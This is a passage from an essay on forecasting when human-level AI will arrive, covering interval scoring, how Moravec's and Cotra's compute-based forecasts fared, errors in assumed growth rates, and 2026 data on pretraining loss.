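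Widening both ends equally would have hidden the direction of the errors, which was plain in the record. Calibrating each end separately takes more data. A 90% interval needs at least 19 cases instead of nine, and with so few cases the extreme errors are partly luck. But some records are lopsided. Shlyakhter got a better fit to his physics data when he analysed positive and negative errors separately.

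### Charging for width

Anyone can avoid misses by giving an enormous interval, so a fair test has to charge for width. The interval score does this using only the two ends of the interval, whereas the logarithmic score needs the whole distribution. For an interval from L to U that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the score is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside)

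Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each order of magnitude of width adds one point to the score, and each order of magnitude by which the interval misses the true value adds 20.

If the true requirement is 10^48 FLOP, the narrow interval from the earlier example, 39.7 to 46.3, misses it by 1.7 orders of magnitude. Its score is its width plus the penalty for missing, 6.6 + 34 = 40.6. The widened interval, 35.6 to 50.4, contains the truth, so its score is just its width, 14.8. If the requirement is 10^45, both intervals contain it, and the narrow one scores better, with 6.6 against 14.8. An interval from 10^20 to 10^66 would contain the truth in either case but would score 46, which is worse than the narrow interval's score when it misses.

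The penalty of 20 gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. If she raises the upper end slightly, the penalty for width always increases, but the penalty for missing falls by 20 times as much if the truth lies beyond the interval's upper end. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above it. Her best interval leaves 5% of her probability above it and, by the same reasoning, 5% below.

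### What carries over to required compute

All of these methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* makes the assumption explicit for weather, population and economic forecasts, where forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. No estimate of the compute required for human-level AI has yet been checked against the outcome. The forecaster could use estimates for narrower abilities, such as playing chess or recognising objects, but she would have to argue that the errors are of the same kind. Without checked estimates, she can't use conformal prediction, and she has no record of past errors to show whether she should extend one end of the interval further than the other.

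The estimator can borrow from another field the factor by which experts underestimate their errors, but not the size of the errors themselves. A physicist who misjudges a constant is usually wrong by a tiny fraction of its value. Using physicists' record to get a t of three or seven orders of magnitude therefore assumes that experts misjudge large and small errors by the same proportion. Each t also depends on the estimator's own figure for scatter. If she had put it at one order of magnitude instead of two, every value of t in the table would halve.

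More estimates won't help much if they share a method. Cotra's anchors mostly depend on one figure for the brain's computing speed, so nine estimates built on that figure would not be nine independent estimates. The physicists Bailey discusses could at least repeat an experiment with different instruments, yet he still warns that past agreement sets only a lower limit on how heavy the tails are, because "multiple measurements may all agree but all be (somewhat) wrong".

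Applying a factor from the table can also count the same uncertainty twice, because the factors come mostly from people who had left something out of their intervals. Cotra had already allowed for much doubt about her method, and her distribution spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Multiplying that by 1.9 would give about 42 orders, with a lower end near 10^13.5 FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a fraction of a second. The table's factors suit a forecaster who has counted only the scatter in her inputs, while one who has already included an offset should check whether it is large enough.

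*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes a dilemma between safety and precision for physicists who set the values of constants. Forecasters face it too, since an interval of 27 orders of magnitude is likely to contain the true value but gives little information about when AI will arrive. For some decisions, though, the exact width matters less than it seems to. In the earlier example, once the forecaster had ruled out the amounts of compute that developers had already tried, her probability of human-level AI within eight years stayed between 13% and 18% for any standard deviation from four to sixteen orders of magnitude. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival would probably make the same choice at 13% as at 18%.

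## How forecasts from compute estimates turned out

Humbali's rule applies only if a forecaster cannot tell which way her estimate is wrong. Some forecasts based on compute are now old enough that we can check which way they erred and whether anyone could have known the direction beforehand. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10^13 operations a second to match a human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010.

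### Moravec's hardware and his dates

The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. A footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* dates its arrival to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at 3.6 × 10^13 operations a second in June 2002, according to TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, adds that Virginia Tech passed 10^13 with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about $6 million. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine to exceed 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times the 10^13 mark (TOP500, *June 2008*, 2008).

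Human-level AI did not arrive in 2002 or 2010. Yudkowsky counts this as a failed forecast, and Karnofsky also took Moravec to have predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. But Moravec's own dates from the period are later. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected robots with about the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, and robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040. The forecast for 2030 to 2040 is still open, but the inference Humbali defends in the dialogue's 1988 scene clearly failed. He says that a forecaster who doubts Moravec's method should widen her distribution and centre it on 2010.

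The dialogue also shows how wide that distribution would have had to be. The Moravec character allows for an error of three orders of magnitude in either direction. He thinks this would shift the date by only ten years, so he offers 2000 to 2020. Humbali suggests a much wider range. He thinks human-level AI is unlikely to exist while the best computers manage only 10^7 operations a second, and likely to exist once they reach 10^19. Yudkowsky notes that ten of Google's TPU v4 pods, which are large clusters of AI chips, provided 10^19 in 2021. Hardware had therefore reached the top of a range that extended six orders of magnitude each way, and nobody had built human-level AI. Humbali's forecast didn't quite fail, because he said only "likely" and the ten pods may never have run a single AI together. But the result suggests that the interval should not have been based on doubt about the brain's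 speed, since what people lacked was knowledge of how to use the hardware.

### Whether anyone could have known the direction

Moravec's figure of 10^13 operations a second was much too low as a guide to the compute needed to produce a human-level AI with the methods developers actually adopted. A machine of that speed completes about 3 × 10^20 operations in a year, so it would have needed about 300 years to train GPT-3 and about 160,000 years for the largest training run at the start of 2025.

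Moravec's estimate of the brain's compute may still be about right for running a human-level system once one exists. He raised it tenfold twice, from 10^12 in 1974 to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. He made the second change by scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. Cotra's figure for the brain is ten times higher still, and nobody has settled which is best.

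Many of Moravec's colleagues expected his estimate to be wrong in the opposite direction, as too high. In the 1970s AI researchers used machines that ran about 10^6 operations a second. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought such machines were already sufficient for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. To people who shared that view, an estimate of 10^12 looked "horribly pessimistic". Polling the experts about the direction of the error would therefore have misled a forecaster.

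In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character thinks the direction of Moravec's error should have been obvious, because he counted the compute needed to run a brain and left out the compute needed to train it. Yudkowsky replies that this is obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning. In 1988, someone building a chess program wrote the code and ran it, and most AI had little or no training phase. Even in 2007, the winning entry for that year's Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Nobody had a standard way to turn much more compute into much better results, so its designers did not train one enormous model.

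Yudkowsky is convincing about the size of the error but less so about its direction. Anyone in 1988 could have noticed that a newborn brain needs years of experience before it can do much. Including that experience could only have raised the estimate. But 32 years of learning at 10^13 operations a second comes to 10^22 operations, only a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A forecaster could have seen that the figure was too low as a total for producing a mind, corrected it, and still been far off.

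The 10^43 figure is probably too high, though the evidence is less direct. Nobody has tested it, because the largest training run at the start of 2025 was 17 orders of magnitude smaller. If developers build human-level AI in the next decade or two, they will almost certainly use far fewer physical operations, and 10^43 will have been an enormous overestimate of what they needed. If they don't, we still won't know whether it was too high. The other biological estimate, by contrast, was too low for its purpose. Two cases can't establish how often such estimates err in each direction, but they count against a rule that biological estimates always err on the same side.

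One person's conclusion that AGI "isn't coming any time soon" depended at least as much on an unstated growth rate as on his calculation about brains, so it was fragile even if his number was right. If 10^43 is a requirement in 2020 terms, it is 20 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude) would reach it around 2040. Nobody knows whether growth can continue that long, or whether efficiency gains measured on today's models would carry over to something like a rerun of evolution.

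### The growth rates in the 2020 forecast

Cotra's forecast had the same problem. Her median date of 2052 has not arrived, so the forecast can't be called wrong yet, but the growth she assumed can already be compared with what happened. Scott Alexander does this in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Crox checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

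Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast companies would increase spending and how fast compute would get cheaper. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which added somewhat to the growth in effective compute. Their large mistake was about algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year but which became three times as efficient each year. Overall, Alexander says, they assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

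The shortfall is 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, of which algorithms account for 0.36, or about three-quarters. The assumed total growth of 3.6-fold a year is easy to confuse with Alexander's figure for the observed growth in physical compute alone, which is also 3.6-fold. Crox gave a lower figure for the growth in Davidson's model, about 2.5-fold a year, and a slightly higher one for observed growth, about 12-fold. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's median requirement.

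| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to close a gap of 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Davidson's model, according to Crox) | 0.40 | 30 |
| 3.6-fold (assumed, according to Alexander) | 0.56 | 22 |
| 10.7-fold (observed) | 1.03 | 12 |

Starting from 2020, these rates give 2050, 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she did not assume constant growth. She capped how far better algorithms could reduce each anchor's requirement. For the medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily, the cap was three orders of magnitude by 2100. At the observed rate, better algorithms reduced the compute required by about that much between 2020 and 2026.

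### A correction in the wrong direction

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, halved about every 16 months. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

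She then adjusted these figures towards slower progress, ending with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark such as image recognition, but could not yet measure progress on a transformative model. They would have to work on substitutes instead, and perhaps on several partly separate problems such as vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

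Those readers would have been right, because progress at the frontier of AI was faster than the study had measured. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the simple gains. The study measured progress on matching AlexNet, which was easy by 2019, while pushing the frontier was still hard.

This case is some evidence against the view that a forecaster should move her central estimate whenever she has an argument about the direction of error. Cotra had a sensible argument for moving hers, but doing so took her further from the truth. If she had kept the 16-month figure and only widened the interval around it, as Humbali would advise, she would have assumed growth of about 68% a year instead of 30%, which would have removed roughly a third of her error on algorithms. The other two-thirds came from using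 a study of an easy task, and widening the interval would not have moved her central estimate to correct for that.

### What a distribution for growth would have changed

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it treated variables such as algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Cotra's distribution for required compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, but she converted it into dates using a single best guess for each growth rate.

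An error in required compute stays the same size over time, while an error in growth accumulates. An estimate of required compute that is off by three orders of magnitude is still off by three ten years later. The growth shortfall of 0.47 orders a year comes to nearly 3 orders after six years and more than 9 after twenty.

Replacing the single value with a distribution would not have corrected the forecast. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the gap between available and required compute is a bell curve centred on 12 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 6.7, about the width of Cotra's. If she assumes growth of 0.56 orders a year, the chance that supply meets the requirement within ten years is 17%. If she treats growth as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25 orders a year around the same centre, the chance rises only to 18%. If she uses the observed growth rate,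 it rises to 40%.

Uncertainty about growth adds so little because the interval for required compute is already very wide. If the standard deviation for the requirement had been two orders of magnitude, allowing for uncertain growth would have raised the ten-year chance from 0.06% to 2.2%, a far larger proportional increase. The error in Cotra's dates came mainly from a misplaced central estimate of growth, which symmetric widening does not correct.

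Alexander makes a better case for Hobbhahn's suggestion to give each input a distribution. This would have made it easy to run a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each input affects the answer. The analysis might have shown Cotra that algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least, deserved more of her time. She did discuss which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools to change them, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as what Alexander considers the current median.

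Hobbhahn also moved the median forecast earlier, to 2036, by assuming that compute requirements would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years and by lowering the estimate of the computing speed a transformative model would need. He said he had collected his disagreements with Cotra regardless of their direction, and would have argued for later dates if that was what they implied. Although he had two more years of data than she did, he still expected algorithms to improve by only 54–70% a year, and the observed rate was 200%.

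### How much the requirement had to change

Alexander suggests that correcting the growth rates is nearly enough to fix the forecast, and says that Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. But in that recalculation, using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

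Crox lowered Davidson's median for required compute because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes that automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them, so an estimate of what current systems can do determines the compute needed for full automation. Crox admitted that 2.5% was hard to justify from data and considered values from 1% to 10%, but this method at least uses evidence about AI itself. It lowered the median by 3.7 orders of magnitude, which accounted for about half of the change in his dates. Correcting only the growth rates and keeping Davidson's median would have given a forecast of 2034.

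There is less evidence about whether Cotra's own median for required compute was too high. Alexander thinks her anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have left. He thinks her short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and he doubts that training would need feedback over years. That leaves the middle of her range, and removing the other anchors barely changes the result. He can't tell whether this vindicates the method or was luck.

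His argument against the short-horizon anchor is weaker than it looks. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it reached about 10^29 in 2020 terms by 2026. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 but two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor's 10^31. Effective compute had not yet reached that level, so the absence of transformative AI could not refute the short-horizon anchor. The length of a task that an AI can complete is also a different quantity from Cotra's effective horizon, which is how long it takes to tell whether a change improved the model.

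### Which critics got the direction right

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late, and some of her own technical advisers had thought her probabilities too low. Kokotajlo argued that her distribution for required compute should be substantially lower. He recalls changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky later objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to suit their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that intuitions and models usually influence each other.

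Yudkowsky expected earlier dates than Cotra because he thought either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better before 2050. Alexander credits him for that reasoning, but points out that deep learning did pay off quickly and that no new paradigm had appeared by early 2026. Yudkowsky had also suspected that models built like GPT-3 would soon stop improving. He was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but his reasons have mostly not come true, so his record is weaker evidence that the error was foreseeable.

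Other well-qualified people thought Cotra's dates were too early. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast long-term risks. Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, such as the price of compute, spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of training. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put the superforecasters' answers into the model. It gave a 35% chance that developers could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2070, and a 60% chance by 2100. With Cotra's own inputs, it had given about 46% by 2050.

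Cotra's inputs already assumed growth that was too slow, and the superforecasters' inputs gave even later dates, although they had two more years of data. Hadshar found that some of the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 looked inaccurate by 2023, when Epoch AI published new estimates of prices and spending. Cotra's model requires growth rates for the whole century, and the superforecasters' slower rates may fit the period after 2030 better.

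The superforecasters also trusted the model much less than these results suggest. One question asked for the chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, which is one definition of a transformative effect. The superforecasters' median answer was 2.75%, and the experts' was 19%. Most of the superforecasters' doubt was therefore about whether affordable compute would lead to such growth at all, and no adjustment to the interval for required compute would have captured it.

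In 2022, informed people disagreed about the direction of Cotra's error, so the direction was close to unknown to an outsider with no strong view. The growth data that settled much of the question began to accumulate soon afterwards.

### Why a run of revisions proves little

Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction may have been ignoring something they could have foreseen. Several revisions since 2020 fit this pattern. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. According to Alexander, Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by allowing AI to speed up its own development, and Crox then moved it to about 2030. Hobbhahn's personal median fell to 2030 or earlier by the end of 2023.

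Other revisions don't fit this pattern. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier since late 2025, and Kokotajlo and Erdil have moved in opposite directions since 2023. People who began with distant dates have mostly revised towards the 2030s, as have some who began with very near dates. This looks more like convergence than a shared bias, and a forecaster could not have used the convergence without knowing whether the early or the late forecasts were wrong.

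Even if every revision goes in the same direction, that can easily be luck. If revisions are independent and equally likely to go either way, three will agree a quarter of the time and six about 3% of the time. These revisions were not independent, because Hobbhahn and Crox both updated Cotra's framework with newer data on algorithms, and everyone saw the same language models appear. Ten forecasters who respond to one surprise provide little more evidence of bias than one forecaster does. The size of Cotra's own revision is unremarkable, since her original distribution gave roughly a one in four chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2040.

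A forecaster can revise her predictions in one direction most of the time without violating conservation of expected evidence. Yudkowsky cites a rule of thumb from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. This pattern may be a bias, but it can also occur without one. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year. Her median wait is always thirty years, so every year without AI moves her predicted date one year later. She has a 79% chance of making ten such revisions in a row, and they would not be evidence of a mistake. If AI had arrived, her date would have moved thirty years earlier at once.

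As time passes without the predicted event, such a forecaster's date moves later, so a move to an earlier date is more informative than a move to a later one. Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 therefore reflects new information, but that does not mean she could have predicted this information in 2020.

Checking the inputs is a better test because their errors are easier to separate. Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors about growth happened to share the direction of her large one. If they had a common cause, such as a habit of choosing cautious values, she could have corrected for it. But spending and prices came out close to her forecasts, and her choice of benchmark explains the one large error, so that error is weak evidence of a general habit.

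### The change in pretraining loss in 2026

New data from OpenAI suggest that growth rates may have shifted again. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

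To convert this into effective compute, a forecaster needs a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of the training run. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is effective compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are constants. Under this law, every tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor. Steady growth should therefore lower the loss by less each year. If the law holds, a sevenfold faster fall means that the logarithm of effective compute has been growing more than seven times as fast as before.

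Progress may not continue at the new rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements almost together. If so, the slow period before February made later progress look faster. The average fall over the whole record since late 2022 is about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one. gw treats this as the default explanation rather than an established fact, and one company's record is not enough to distinguish a delayed catch-up from a lasting change. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's curve, so forecasters can now compare two companies.

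Kaplan points out that loss also does not reflect the capabilities models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to solve science problems and write code. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which rely heavily on that stage and on extra computation when answering. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning.

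Capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived, while pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026. A forecaster who fitted a single growth rate to either series would have missed the change in the other. About six of Cotra's original twelve orders of magnitude remain, and effective compute will cover them in a little under six years if it keeps growing 10.7-fold a year. It will take about three years if its annual growth in orders of magnitude doubles, and about eleven if that growth halves.
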